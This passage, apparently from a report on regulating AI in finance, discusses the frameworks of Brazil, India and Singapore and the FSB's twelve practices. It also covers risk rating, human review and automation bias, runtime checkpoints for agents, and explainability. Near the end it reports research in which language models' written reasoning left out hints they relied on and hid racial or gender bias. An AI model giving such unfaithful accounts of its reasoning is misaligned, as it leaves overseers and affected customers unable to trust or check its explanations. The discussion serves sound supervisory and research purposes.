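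Consumer law also applies. Article 30 of Brazil's Consumer Defence Code requires suppliers to honour sufficiently precise information they give about a product, and the courts apply the code to banks. If the imaginary bank's chatbot invented a low fee for early repayment, a Brazilian customer would have a good argument for paying only that fee. The code dates from 1990, but it can apply to chatbots because the duty depends on what the customer was told, not on how the bank produced the information.

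Data protection law fits less well. Article 20 of Brazil's general data protection law lets people request a review of decisions made solely by automated processing, including those about their credit profile. South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act and Kenya's Data Protection Act also have provisions on solely automated decisions. The bank's drafting tool may fall outside all three laws because a credit officer corrects and signs each draft. If the officer signs 40 drafts a day without reading them, the decision is effectively automated, but an applicant would have trouble proving it.

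Brazil's general AI bill would go further. Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced PL 2338/2023 in May 2023. The Senate passed an amended version on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025. The Senate's version bans some uses of AI, places extra duties on high-risk ones and sets rules for generative and general-purpose systems. Fines could reach R$50 million per violation, or 2% of revenue for a company. The data protection authority would coordinate enforcement, and regulators such as the central bank would act in their own sectors.

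For finance, the main advantage of a general law of this kind is that it can apply to the companies that build and supply AI systems, whereas a central bank's powers are mostly limited to banks. The drawbacks are that bankers and their customers would depend on a text also written for hospitals, employers and police forces, and that a legislature takes longer than a central bank to correct a mistake.

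Other regulators use forms between these. Indonesia's financial services authority published a guide to AI governance for banks in April 2025. Bank Negara Malaysia, the country's central bank, published a discussion paper in August 2025 to gather views before deciding what rules it needed. Qatar's central bank issued an AI guideline in September 2024 under which firms must seek its approval before launching certain systems. That requirement is stricter than the word "guideline" suggests, so a document's title is not a reliable sign of how binding it is.

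### The FSB's twelve sound practices

Regulators still deciding what to ask for can borrow from the FSB's practices. The FSB published a draft on 10 June 2026 and gave the public six weeks to comment. The final report came out in mid-October and, like the draft, has 12 practices, according to Lai (2026) in *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*.

The practices fall into three groups. A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026) explains that the first four concern governance across the organisation, while practices 5 to 10 concern managing risk as AI systems are developed and used. The remaining two deal with cyber, technology and third-party risks. This structure closely resembles that of the MAS guidelines, which also begin with the board, continue through the life cycle and cover suppliers separately. MAS's Ho Hern Shin led the FSB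 work, and the two final texts came out about a week apart.

The FSB addresses much of the report to boards and senior managers, and strongly encourages them to refer to the practices when they plan strategy and manage risk. According to Orrick (2026), the FSB did not intend the practices as an international standard or a prescriptive approach. It also did not design them for the risks of frontier (the most capable) AI models, although it says some of the practices would help with those risks.

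The practices can still put pressure on firms once supervisors start using them. Freas and colleagues expect them to influence supervisors, and they advise financial firms to compare their own governance with the practices now. An examiner in a country with no AI guidelines could ask a bank which of the 12 it follows and why it does not follow the others. The bank would have no legal duty to answer in those terms, but admitting that it had not read the practices would make a bad impression.

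The FSB planned the final version of the report as a product of the United States' year leading the G20, the group of large economies, according to FinTech Global's *New FSB framework targets AI risks in financial sector* (2026). Yet the US banking agencies had left generative AI out of their own guidance on models only months earlier.

India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa belong to the FSB, so they have more say over the text than Kenya, Malaysia, Thailand and Qatar, which are not members. Some of these non-members' views can reach the FSB through the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, a network of central banks and regulators mainly from developing and emerging economies. The Alliance and a South African association of savings and investment firms both responded to the consultation (FSB, 2026).

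### Flexibility against enforceability

The usual argument for guidelines is that AI changes too fast for fixed rules. Fintech News Singapore reports that Gan Kim Yong, the chairman of MAS, says a principles-based approach helps institutions manage risk proportionately as AI evolves. Firms tend to agree. MAS reported "strong support" for this approach from respondents to its consultation, and ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible adoption while protecting consumers and markets. But firms' support is weak evidence that an approach protects customers, since firms would also like guidelines that required very little of them.

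The argument that AI changes too quickly for binding rules works best against detailed technical ones. If a 2022 rule had required banks to explain every model with a particular method, it would have been awkward to apply to a chatbot a year later. But a binding rule can also be general. A requirement that banks keep an up-to-date register of their AI systems would have made sense in 2018 and still does, and generative AI does not require regulators to make it optional.

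Guidelines can also be slow. MAS took almost 11 months to finalise its draft guidelines, and the last sections will apply nearly three years after the draft. Binding law can take even longer. PL 2338/2023 took 19 months to pass one house of Brazil's Congress. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready. A central bank with power to issue binding directions can avoid much of this delay, because it doesn't need a new law each time.

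Proportionality is a better argument for guidelines. A credit union with one purchased chatbot should not need the same committees as a bank with 200 AI systems, and an examiner can apply a guideline differently to each. Binding rules can do some of this by setting requirements by size class, such as the five classes Brazil already uses for prudential rules. But size is a crude measure of AI risk, because a tiny online lender may use a model for every credit decision while a much larger bank uses AI only to sort its post.

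To adjust a principle such as "adequate testing" to each case, an examiner needs to know what good testing of a language model looks like and must be ready to defend that view against a bank's better-paid specialists. MAS has the staff to do this for its largest institutions, but a central bank with three AI specialists and 600 institutions to supervise does not, and its banks will soon learn that it rarely checks. Such a regulator would get less from Singapore's guidelines than Singapore does, even if it copied them word for word.

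Simple binding duties are easier to supervise because a generalist examiner can check whether a bank has a register, whether each system has a named owner and whether the bank reported a serious failure on time. A binding rule also helps the bank in negotiations. A foreign supplier may refuse a mid-sized bank that says its supervisor would prefer notice of model changes. If the law forbids the bank to sign without a clause requiring that notice, the supplier has to accept the clause or lose every bank in the country as a customer. A supplier might choose to leave a small market, so a regulator should find out what suppliers already offer elsewhere before it makes a clause compulsory.

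Outsiders also can't easily see how guidelines are enforced, because examiners usually discuss a bank's weaknesses with it in private. Customers therefore can't tell whether a guideline has any effect, and in most cases they can't sue over a breach. Banks complain that an examiner's reading of a vague expectation can become a requirement in practice, without the public process for a formal rule or a penalty notice to appeal against. Linklaters described the draft's controls as ones that institutions "must adopt", even though MAS calls the document guidelines.

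Binding rules also have a well-known weakness, because firms can comply with their wording without achieving their purpose. A bank can fill in every field of a compulsory register and still run a bad chatbot. The Indian survey figures show that few institutions had basic controls before the RBI specifically asked for them. They don't show how many would have added useful controls under a guideline, or controls that exist only on paper under a rule, so they can't settle which approach works better.

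For a regulator with few specialists, the best choice is probably a short list of binding duties, with guidelines for the rest. The binding duties would be ones that anyone can check, such as keeping the register, naming an owner, keeping the audit log and reporting serious failures. Guidelines would cover matters of judgement, such as how to test a drafting tool or how much a credit officer must read before signing. Without waiting for a general AI law, the RBI could add the binding duties to its Master Directions, and the Banco Central do Brasil could add them to its rules on outsourcing and risk management.

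## Rating each use by risk and deciding where a person must approve

A regulator that wants banks to test their AI systems must also say how much testing each system needs. A tool that drafts loan assessments needs more testing than one that shortens internal reports, because its mistakes do more damage. Most frameworks therefore scale controls to risk materiality, meaning how much harm a use could do. Uses rated high-risk usually require more testing, closer monitoring and a person's approval of the output. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than many policies assume, because people often approve incorrect AI output.

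### How the frameworks grade a use

In draft guidelines published in November 2025, MAS asked firms to rate every AI use in their inventories on impact, complexity and reliance. According to Hogan Lovells' *From principles to practice*, impact is what a failure could do to the firm, its customers and others; complexity depends on the technology, the application and the data; and reliance covers how much autonomy the system has and how closely people oversee it. Chambers' *Fintech 2026* adds that impact also covers misuse, and that a novel technology counts as more complex.

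Much else in the draft depends on the rating, including how thoroughly a firm tests a system, how fully it must be able to explain the output and how closely it checks the supplier. Xinhua reported that the final guidelines keep this risk-proportionate approach.

According to Baker McKenzie, the draft called for two ratings of each use. Inherent risk is the risk before any controls, and residual risk is what remains once they are in place. A supervisor needs both ratings because, if a bank reports only that its chatbot is "low risk", the examiner can't tell whether the chatbot is harmless or the bank is relying on a filter that might fail.

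In India, the RBI committee would leave most of the work of rating uses by risk to the banks. Each bank would set out risk categories for its board to approve, and audits would be based on those categories. The committee also wanted people to oversee autonomous systems, especially in medium- and high-risk uses.

Banks that choose their own risk categories can fit the scale to their business, but they also have a reason to choose low ratings. Two Indian banks could buy the same chatbot and rate it differently. A supervisor can check for this fairly easily by collecting many banks' ratings for one kind of tool and asking the banks with the lowest ratings to justify them.

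The European Union's AI Act classifies a use as high-risk if it appears in an annex to the law. The annex includes AI that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals, but not AI that detects fraud. A compliance officer can check whether a use is high-risk without scoring it, but the list can omit harmful uses that its drafters didn't think of.

### Rating three uses at one bank

The imaginary bank now adds a third tool to its chatbot and loan-drafting tool, one that summarises internal policies and long reports for staff. Suppose it scores each tool from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each of Singapore's draft dimensions. The scale and scores are illustrative.

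The document summariser scores 1 for impact, because a bad summary mostly wastes time and staff can open the original. It scores 2 for complexity, because it uses a language model but only for one narrow task. It scores 1 for reliance, because an employee reads the summary before acting on it.

A wrong answer from the chatbot might cost a customer a modest fee, but the same error could reach thousands of people, so impact is rated 2. Complexity is rated 3 because the public can ask the chatbot anything, in several languages. Reliance is also rated 3 because nobody at the bank reads an answer before the customer does.

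The loan-drafting tool scores 3 for impact because a bad draft could lead the bank to refuse a loan to a sound business or lend to a borrower who can't repay. It scores 3 for complexity because it extracts figures from scanned accounts and then writes an argument about them. It scores 2 for reliance because a credit officer starts from the tool's draft but corrects and signs every one.

| Use | Impact | Complexity | Reliance | Total |
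|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document summariser | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Customer chatbot | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Loan-drafting tool | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

The chatbot and the loan tool both score 8, but they need different controls. The chatbot needs safeguards that work without an employee in the conversation, such as quoting fees only from the current schedule and passing the customer to a person when the schedule has no answer. The loan tool needs an officer to check the draft carefully.

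Adding up the scores can also hide a serious risk. A simple automated scorecard that an officer always reviews might get 3 for impact and 1 for each of the other two scores, a total of 5. That is only one point above the document summariser, even though the scorecard helps decide who gets a loan. A sensible bank would treat any use with an impact of 3 as high-risk, whatever the total.

The officer's signature already lowered the loan tool's reliance score from 3 to 2 in the inherent rating. If the bank also lists the signature as a control to lower the residual rating, it counts the same check twice. If the officer signs without reading, both reductions are wrong.

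Ratings also go out of date when people find new uses for a tool. Suppose the complaints team starts using the summariser to decide which complaints to uphold. The bank needs to rate it again because the same software now has a much higher impact.

### Where two frameworks disagree

Singapore's draft and the EU's list would probably treat the loan tool differently. The tool rates as high risk on Singapore's dimensions because a bad draft could do a lot of harm. The EU's list covers the creditworthiness of natural persons, so it doesn't cover an assessment of a limited company. If the furniture maker is a sole trader, the same tool assesses a person and the EU category can apply, though the harm to the owner might be much the same in both cases.

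The EU law also has an exception for AI that only does preparatory work for a human assessment, and a bank might argue that writing a draft qualifies. But the exception doesn't apply to systems that profile individuals, and assessing a sole trader's finances may well count as profiling. Singapore's approach avoids most of this argument over definitions, though it leaves room for disagreement over whether to score an impact as 2 or 3.

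India and Singapore could rate the chatbot's risk differently. Suppose the bank launches it in Odia for people opening their first account. The RBI committee wants lighter compliance for low-risk AI that widens access, so an Indian bank has a good reason to call the chatbot low-risk. Singapore's three dimensions don't lower the rating for inclusion. If anything, the impact score should rise, because first-time customers are easier to mislead. A regulator could reconcile the two views by rating the harm first and stating separately how much extra risk it accepts for the sake of access. Otherwise, a chatbot could be rated safer than it is because it is useful.

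### Where a person comes in

Human oversight takes three main forms. In the strictest, known as "human in the loop", a person approves each output before anyone acts on it. In a looser form, the system runs while someone monitors it and can stop it. In the loosest, staff review past outputs and correct what they can.

Human approval suits decisions that are serious, fairly rare and hard to undo. The bank's 40 credit officers handle about 300 applications a month, seven or eight each, so they have time to read every draft. Having a person approve every chatbot answer would defeat the purpose of the chatbot, so monitoring fits better. Staff might watch the rate of complaints and unanswered questions, and switch the tool off if either jumps. For the summariser, an occasional review of old summaries is probably enough.

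Regulators don't always accept that reasoning for chatbots. In an August 2024 circular on generative AI and consumer protection, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) told banks to keep a human in the loop for customer-facing uses while the technology was at an early stage. Human review is expensive, but it gives the bank a record of real mistakes before the chatbot answers customers alone.

Whether review after the event catches errors depends heavily on how many outputs staff read. If 1% of chatbot answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 has about a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong answer. With 300 answers, the chance rises to about 95%. Reviewers still have to recognise the error, and by then the customer may already have paid the wrong fee.

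Whichever form of oversight a bank chooses, the person needs the power and the knowledge to intervene. According to Hogan Lovells, the Singapore draft expected firms to give overseers both and to design systems that people can oversee. A junior officer who can accept an AI-generated draft with one click, but must write a page of justification to reject it, has formal authority but little practical power to intervene.

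### How many errors reviewers miss

Suppose the drafting tool produces 10,000 loan files and 2% of them, or 200, contain an error serious enough to change the decision. If officers catch 60% of these, they miss 80. The imaginary bank would take almost three years to process 10,000 files, so it would make two or three wrong decisions a month, each signed by an officer.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. If officers wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 good drafts, they create 98 new mistakes, which is more than the 80 they missed. A bank that counts only the errors its staff catch will overestimate how much the review reduces errors.

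A second reviewer who also caught 60% would cut the remaining 80 errors to 32, but only if the two reviewers tended to miss different errors. They would probably miss many of the same ones, because both would read the same fluent draft, and the second would also see the first officer's signature on it. The second check would work better if that reviewer saw the company's accounts before the draft.

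The assumed catch rate of 60% may be too high. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an AI assistant set up to get some of them wrong. People who consulted it followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Paying for correct answers and giving feedback did not eliminate the problem. If credit officers did as badly, they would catch 40 of the 200 errors and miss 160. They should do better, since they know their subject and their name is on the file, whereas the participants were solving short puzzles outside their jobs.

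Experts can still be misled by a model's errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had each taken 20 hours of AI training. Doctors who saw sound advice from a language model scored 84.9% on diagnosis, while those who saw advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. The trial was small and used written cases, but it tested trained professionals on their own subject.

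Evidence from lending is less common, and it concerns bias more than factual mistakes. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. This suggests that loan officers can't be relied on to notice a biased model. Its bias shows up across many applicants, while an officer sees one at a time.

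The design of the review also affects how many errors people catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an annotation task with AI suggestions. When participants had to correct the errors they flagged, they put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI found more errors. A bank that makes rejecting a draft more work than accepting it should expect more bad drafts to get through.

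A bank can measure its officers' catch rate by planting known errors in a sample of drafts, then removing them before anyone makes a real decision. If officers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. For the 10,000 files, that range corresponds to between 56 and 108 missed errors. An examiner would learn more from this test than from a policy document, and the test requires no access to the model.

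The bank could also focus its officers on the riskiest files. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 files, mostly those with scanned tables or unusual accounts, contain 150 of the 200 errors. If officers checked only those files and caught 80% of the errors because they had more time for each file, they would find 120, the same number as in the original result, while reading 30% of the files. But the other 50 errors would go unchecked, and the bank would need good evidence about which files are risky. For loans, it might be better to spend extra time on the risky files and still read the rest.

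### AI agents and approval at machine speed

An AI agent, such as a chatbot that can waive fees, may act without first producing a draft for a person to read. FinRegLab's *The Next Wave Arrives* (2025) lists possible uses of agents, from fraud defence to helping households manage their money. The bank DBS is already testing agents in Singapore and Hong Kong, according to Lim's *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (2026).

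Having a person approve every step quickly becomes impractical. Suppose the bank's agent handles 2,000 requests a day and takes 15 small steps for each, such as looking up an account or checking a fee. At 30 seconds per approval, the 30,000 approvals would take 250 hours a day, the work of about 31 full-time employees. Those employees would probably stop reading what they approve after the first few hundred.

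A person who approves each action separately can also miss a harmful sequence. For example, an agent might change a customer's phone number, raise the transfer limit and then send a payment. Each step is ordinary, but together they look like account theft. This is one reason the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates Singapore's media and telecoms sectors, wants firms to test whole workflows. IMDA's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the FSB, also recommends testing groups of agents together, because a compromised agent can affect the others.

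In July 2026 MAS, banks and technology firms proposed a framework called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR). Rajah & Tann's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains that SAFR puts a checkpoint between each decision an agent makes and the resulting action. The checkpoint compares the proposed action with the bank's limits and keeps a record. According to Fintech News Singapore, the framework is for agents that might make payments, place trading orders or approve credit, and it also covers when to involve a person.

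A checkpoint can keep up with an agent because a simple one is ordinary software. It doesn't need to understand the agent's reasoning to see that a $500 waiver exceeds a $20 limit. For the imaginary bank's agent, the limits might look like this:

| Limit | Setting | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Can waive listed fees; cannot move money or change contact details | Waivers the customer didn't deserve |
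| Spending caps | $20 per waiver and $2,000 a day in total | Losses up to the cap every day until someone notices |
| Human approval | Any larger waiver, or a second one for the same customer in a month | The approver misses the error |
| Log | The request, the action, the model version and the rule that allowed it | Nobody reads it |
| Stop control | A duty manager can switch the agent off; it stops by itself after 50 waivers in an hour | Waivers made before it stopped |

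The $20 cap applies to each waiver, so without a daily cap, a manipulated agent could grant 5,000 waivers overnight and cost the bank $100,000. The daily cap limits the loss to $2,000. The bank can choose that figure based on how much it could afford to lose before the morning shift.

Stop controls are less useful for payments. Brazil's Pix and India's UPI move money between accounts in seconds, so a bad payment may reach somebody else's account before a manager sees it. An agent with access to either system would need a low cap or a built-in delay for large or unusual payments. The delay would make payments less convenient but give a person time to review them.

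Limits of this kind don't catch actions that are permitted but unfair, which IMDA lists as a separate risk. The bank's agent might waive fees more readily for customers who write in English than for those who write in Odia. If each waiver were under $20, no checkpoint would stop it, and the bank would find the pattern only by comparing results across its logs.

IMDA also suggests limiting which customers, systems or types of risk an agent can deal with at first, then widening its access as staff learn how it behaves. When a person must approve something, the request should be short and show the main risks and a confidence score. This should help tired reviewers, though a high score on a wrong action could make them less careful. IMDA warns about "agent sprawl", where a firm loses track of its agents as they multiply, so it needs to list them in its AI inventory like any other tool.

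SAFR's case studies involve Ant Financial, OCBC, Visa and Mastercard, among others. These firms know payments well but stand to gain from agents. Their examples suggest that banks can build checkpoints, but provide less evidence that checkpoints prevent losses. The framework has no regulatory force. Baker McKenzie's *MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) points out that it is neither guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect.

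Ravi Menon, who used to head MAS, compares agents working within such limits to portfolio managers. A wealthy family doesn't approve every trade its manager makes, but it does set firm boundaries, and Menon sees no reason to give an agent looser ones (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). The comparison supports the idea of a mandate, but it may understate how tight the limits need to be, because an agent can make thousands of trades in a few hours and doesn't face the threat of losing a licence or going to prison, as a manager does. The finance chief of UOB, one of Singapore's three big banks, is also cautious, and Tan (2026), in *AI agents not something to be 'let loose' on customers' life savings*, reports that wide use of payments by agents will depend on how ready firms and regulators are.

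A customer's own agent is harder for a bank to control. If customers give an outside agent their passwords, the bank sees an ordinary login and can't apply its limits for agents. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, warned people against this in November 2026. According to *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (Goh, 2026), MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol that banks could use to check an agent's identity and authority. A customer might then let an agent pay bills of up to $100 and cancel that permission without changing a password.

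The protocol fits into a wider programme. On 18 November 2026, Gan announced three national AI missions for finance, covering safe transactions by agents, financial crime and lending to small businesses (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). Hong Kong's banking regulator launched Project SAGE the same month to explore safeguards for autonomous transactions (Cheng, 2026, *Know your agent*).

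AI agents will probably be handling customers' money before MAS's 2027 consultation on them leads to new guidance. Regulators elsewhere can act sooner by requiring a spending cap, a log and a stop control for every agent that can move money. An examiner can check the cap by watching the bank's staff submit a payment above it in a test system.

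## Explaining decisions made with a model that cannot be inspected

A credit officer who signs a refusal may have to explain it. Suppose the imaginary bank turns down a sole trader after its drafting tool wrote that her income was too irregular. The officer can repeat that reason to her, but nobody at the bank can confirm that irregular income made the draft unfavourable. The model runs on another company's machines, and even if bankers could see its billions of parameters, they would learn little from them.

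Explainability is the extent to which someone can give reasons for a system's output that a given person can understand and check. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) compare several official definitions in *Managing explanations*. They wrote it for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, but the views are their own. US agencies define explainability as how a system uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, asks whether the people affected can understand how the result came about. A page of equations might therefore meet the US definition but not the OECD's.

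### Who needs an explanation

| Person | Question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Refused customer | Why was I refused, and what would change the answer? | The few facts that decided it, in plain words, and a way to dispute them |
| Credit officer | Should I believe this draft? | The page behind every figure, and a warning where a scan was hard to read |
| Validator | Does the tool behave sensibly across many applicants? | Test results for different kinds of applicant, including the failures |
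| Supervisor | Does the bank know the tool's limits, and who accepted them? | The validation report, a signed decision to use the tool, and records that let someone rebuild a single case |

The customer and the officer need a local explanation, which covers one result. The validator mostly needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves in general. A supervisor may need a local explanation to review a complaint about one refusal and a global one to inspect thousands of refusals.

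More detail often makes an explanation worse for the customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. But a short explanation can be useless too. In an example their paper takes from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS), a driver is told that her premium depended 40% on driving history, 30% on vehicle type and 20% on location. She can't tell whether her record raised or lowered the premium, or how much she would save by buying a smaller car.

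A counterfactual explanation, which gives the smallest change that would have altered the result, is more helpful to a rejected applicant. A lender might tell someone who earns £30,000 that it would have approved her loan if she earned £45,000. She can then check the income figure and knows what to aim for. But the lender should be careful with such statements, because it may have replaced the model by the time she earns that much.

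### What the frameworks ask for

The frameworks differ most in who is supposed to understand the system.

| Framework | Who should understand | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| India: RBI committee | The institution | Disclosures, and outcomes that the institution understands |
| Singapore: 2018 principles | The customer, on request | What data the firm used and how the data affected the decision |
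| Singapore: 2025 draft guidelines | Mainly the institution | Controls on transparency and explainability, in proportion to risk |
| FSB: sound practice 8 | Different audiences | Explainable AI where appropriate, or compensating controls |
| Brazil: data protection law, article 20 | The person affected, on request | The criteria and procedures behind a solely automated decision |
| United Arab Emirates: model standards | The institution | Full understanding of any model from a third party |

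The RBI committee's sixth principle, "Understandable by Design", calls understandability "a core design feature, not an afterthought". It requires that "the outcomes should be understood by the entities deploying them", but doesn't state how much understanding is enough. The committee also wants auditors to certify that individual decisions, such as approving a loan, are explainable. It would give customers access to a human representative and a complaints process, but no right to be told the reasons for a decision.

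An older rule already gives Indian borrowers something close to that right. In 2007 the RBI told banks to give applicants the main reasons in writing when they reject an application for a credit card or a loan of any size. The rule applies however the bank reached its decision, so it covers decisions made with the drafting tool as well as those made by a committee of bankers. The bank must give the reasons that led to the rejection "in the opinion of the bank", but a bank that relied on a model's draft may not have a well-founded opinion of its own.

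Singapore's 2018 principles give the most detail on what firms should tell customers. Under the principles, which are voluntary, firms should also provide ways to appeal and request a review. In the later draft guidelines, explainability is one of the controls that depend on a use's risk rating, Fintech News Singapore reported. The bank would therefore have to explain its loan drafts more fully than its document summaries.

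Freas and colleagues summarise the eighth practice of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) as using explainable AI "where appropriate" or implementing compensating controls. A bank can therefore use a model it can't explain if it can show that other safeguards make up for the gap. In its June draft, the FSB also warned that customers who don't know what part AI played may be unable to challenge a decision. It wants boards to consider the effects on customers when they decide how much explanation and redress each use of AI needs.

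Brazil's article 20 legally requires a company that makes a solely automated decision to give "clear and adequate" information about its criteria and procedures, subject to trade secrets. If the company withholds information to protect trade secrets, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The article doesn't require a person to review an automated decision, because the president vetoed that requirement in 2019. A bank could therefore use a second program to review a refusal made by the first.

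Even if the officer's signature takes the refusal outside article 20, Brazilians have other rights over credit scores that apply whether or not the decision was fully automated. The country's top court for non-constitutional matters has held that consumers can ask which personal information went into a score and where it came from. This helps a borrower who was refused because of a scorecard, but a written assessment isn't obviously a score. The AI bill that the Senate passed would fill part of this gap by letting people affected by a high-risk system demand an explanation of a recommendation as well as a decision. A refused borrower would benefit only if the final law treats the credit tool as high-risk.

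South Africa's data protection law has a more practical test. When the law allows an automated decision because safeguards are in place, the firm must give the person enough information about the underlying logic to contest the result. A regulator can apply this test by reading the letter the customer received and identifying what she could dispute.

The Emirati standard is the strictest. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, a bank there must treat any third-party model it doesn't fully understand as unfit for purpose. Read literally, the standard would rule out every rented language model for the uses it covers. Japan's principles instead accept that a bank may have to validate a supplier's model using the best information available.

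### How Shapley values explain a score

Explaining a credit score is easier than explaining a written assessment. If the scoring model is a short list of rules or a sum of points, the bank can read the reasons directly from it. For a more complex model, the bank can use a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards by measuring how the model's output changes with its inputs.

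The best-known method uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. The method treats the features of an application, such as income and repayment history, as the team members and divides the change in the applicant's score among them.

Suppose a model gives an applicant these probabilities of approval:

| Features the model can use | Probability of approval |
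|---|---|
| Neither | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.65 |
| Repayment history only | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.85 |

Income and history together raise the probability by 0.35. Income's share of that increase depends on which feature is added first. If income is first, it adds 0.15 (from 0.50 to 0.65), and history then adds 0.20. If history is first, it adds 0.10, and income then adds 0.25.

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over both orders. Income gets (0.15 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.20, and history gets (0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. These add up to 0.35, the full change. Alone, income would add 0.15 and history 0.10. The other 0.10 appears only when the model has both, because a good income counts for more alongside a good record. The method splits this 0.10 equally between the two features.

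The definition is the same with more features. Let v(S) be the model's output when it can use only the set of features S. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of v(S with i added) − v(S) over every possible order, where S is the set of features that came before i. The number of orders grows from two for two features to 3,628,800 for ten. The number of sets grows more slowly, to 1,024 for ten features and about a million for twenty. SHAP, the software method most banks mean when they talk about Shapley values, uses shortcuts and sampling to estimate the result.

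This approach suits a scoring model well because the model uses a few named features, outputs one number, and always gives the same score for the same input. A bank can run the model thousands of times at almost no cost and doesn't need to see its inner workings.

The numbers still depend on choices the customer never sees. A scoring model usually can't run with income missing, so the method fills in values from a comparison group. In the example, that group had an average probability of 0.50. If the bank instead compares the applicant with borrowers it recently approved, the four probabilities might become 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85. Income would then contribute 0.05 and history 0.10, making history the more important feature even though the applicant, the model and the final score are the same.

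LIME, another common method, creates many slightly altered versions of the applicant's data, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. The formula describes the model only for applicants with similar data. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the weaknesses of post-hoc methods in general: an explanation may not match what the model did, a small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, and no agreed measure exists for deciding whether an explanation is correct. Researchers have also shown that a developer can deliberately build a model that produces misleading explanations.

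A supervisor should treat a SHAP chart as evidence to test. An examiner could ask the bank to redo the chart with another comparison group, or change the income figure and check whether the score changes as the chart suggests.

### Why a written draft is harder

Shapley values divide a number among a model's inputs, but the drafting tool produces two pages of prose. The bank could use the probability of a particular word as that number, but the draft contains hundreds of words, and no single word contains the reason for a refusal.

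Banks also cannot reliably explain a draft by removing parts of the loan file and seeing what changes. A file may contain 10,000 tokens, and removing some of them often leaves nonsense, so the test would measure how the model responds to broken sentences. If training on internet text made the model's assessments of furniture makers more negative, no document in the file contains the cause. Finally, two runs on the same file can differ, so a change in the draft after the bank removes a document might be chance. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, MAS found in its 2024 review of banks that the industry had no established methods for explaining the output of generative AI.

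A bank can still answer the narrower question of how much each document affected the tool's recommendation. It could ask the tool to end each draft with "approve" or "refuse", then run it with every combination of documents. Accounts, bank statements, a tax return and a repayment history make 16 possible sets, including the empty one. Running each set 20 times takes 320 runs and gives an approval rate for each set. The bank can use these rates to calculate each document's Shapley value, which measures its average contribution to the approval rate.

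That would show whether the accounts or the repayment history mattered more to the recommendation, but not which line of the accounts mattered. The result would also be imprecise, because 20 runs measure an approval rate near 50% only to within about 22 percentage points. Covering the bank's 300 applications a month would take 96,000 runs. The bank could reasonably do this for a small sample during validation, but probably not for every customer who asks for a reason.

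### Asking the model for its reasons

Another option is to ask the model to explain its decision. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in text that reads like an explanation, and any of them will give reasons when asked. Several experiments have tested whether such text reveals what influenced the answer.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so the length of an explanation is not evidence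 that it is complete.

Those hints were artificial, and ordinary questions gave lower rates of unfaithful reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. A model that answers yes to both and argues for each has probably made up at least one of the arguments. GPT-4o mini showed this kind of pattern in 13% of pairs, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on did so in 0.04%. The models in both experiments are now old, and the gap between these two rates suggests that a bank should test its own model instead of relying on a general figure.

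In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models job applications along with realistic details about the employer. Interview invitation rates differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women. The models could infer an applicant's background from hints such as the name of a college, and their written reasoning showed no sign of the bias. A credit file contains many similar hints, including surnames, addresses and schools.

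A model's stated reasons can also change from one run to the next even when its answer stays the same, so the reason the furniture maker receives could depend on which run the bank kept.

An officer who reads the model's stated reasoning may catch a mistake that the conclusion alone would hide, such as a confusion between monthly and annual income. The reasoning is much weaker as evidence that nothing else influenced the draft. The bank can test its own tool for other influences by changing only the surname or address in 200 old files. It could compare how often the recommendation changes with how often it changes when the original files are simply rerun, and check whether the drafts ever mention the altered detail.

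### Checking citations and looking inside

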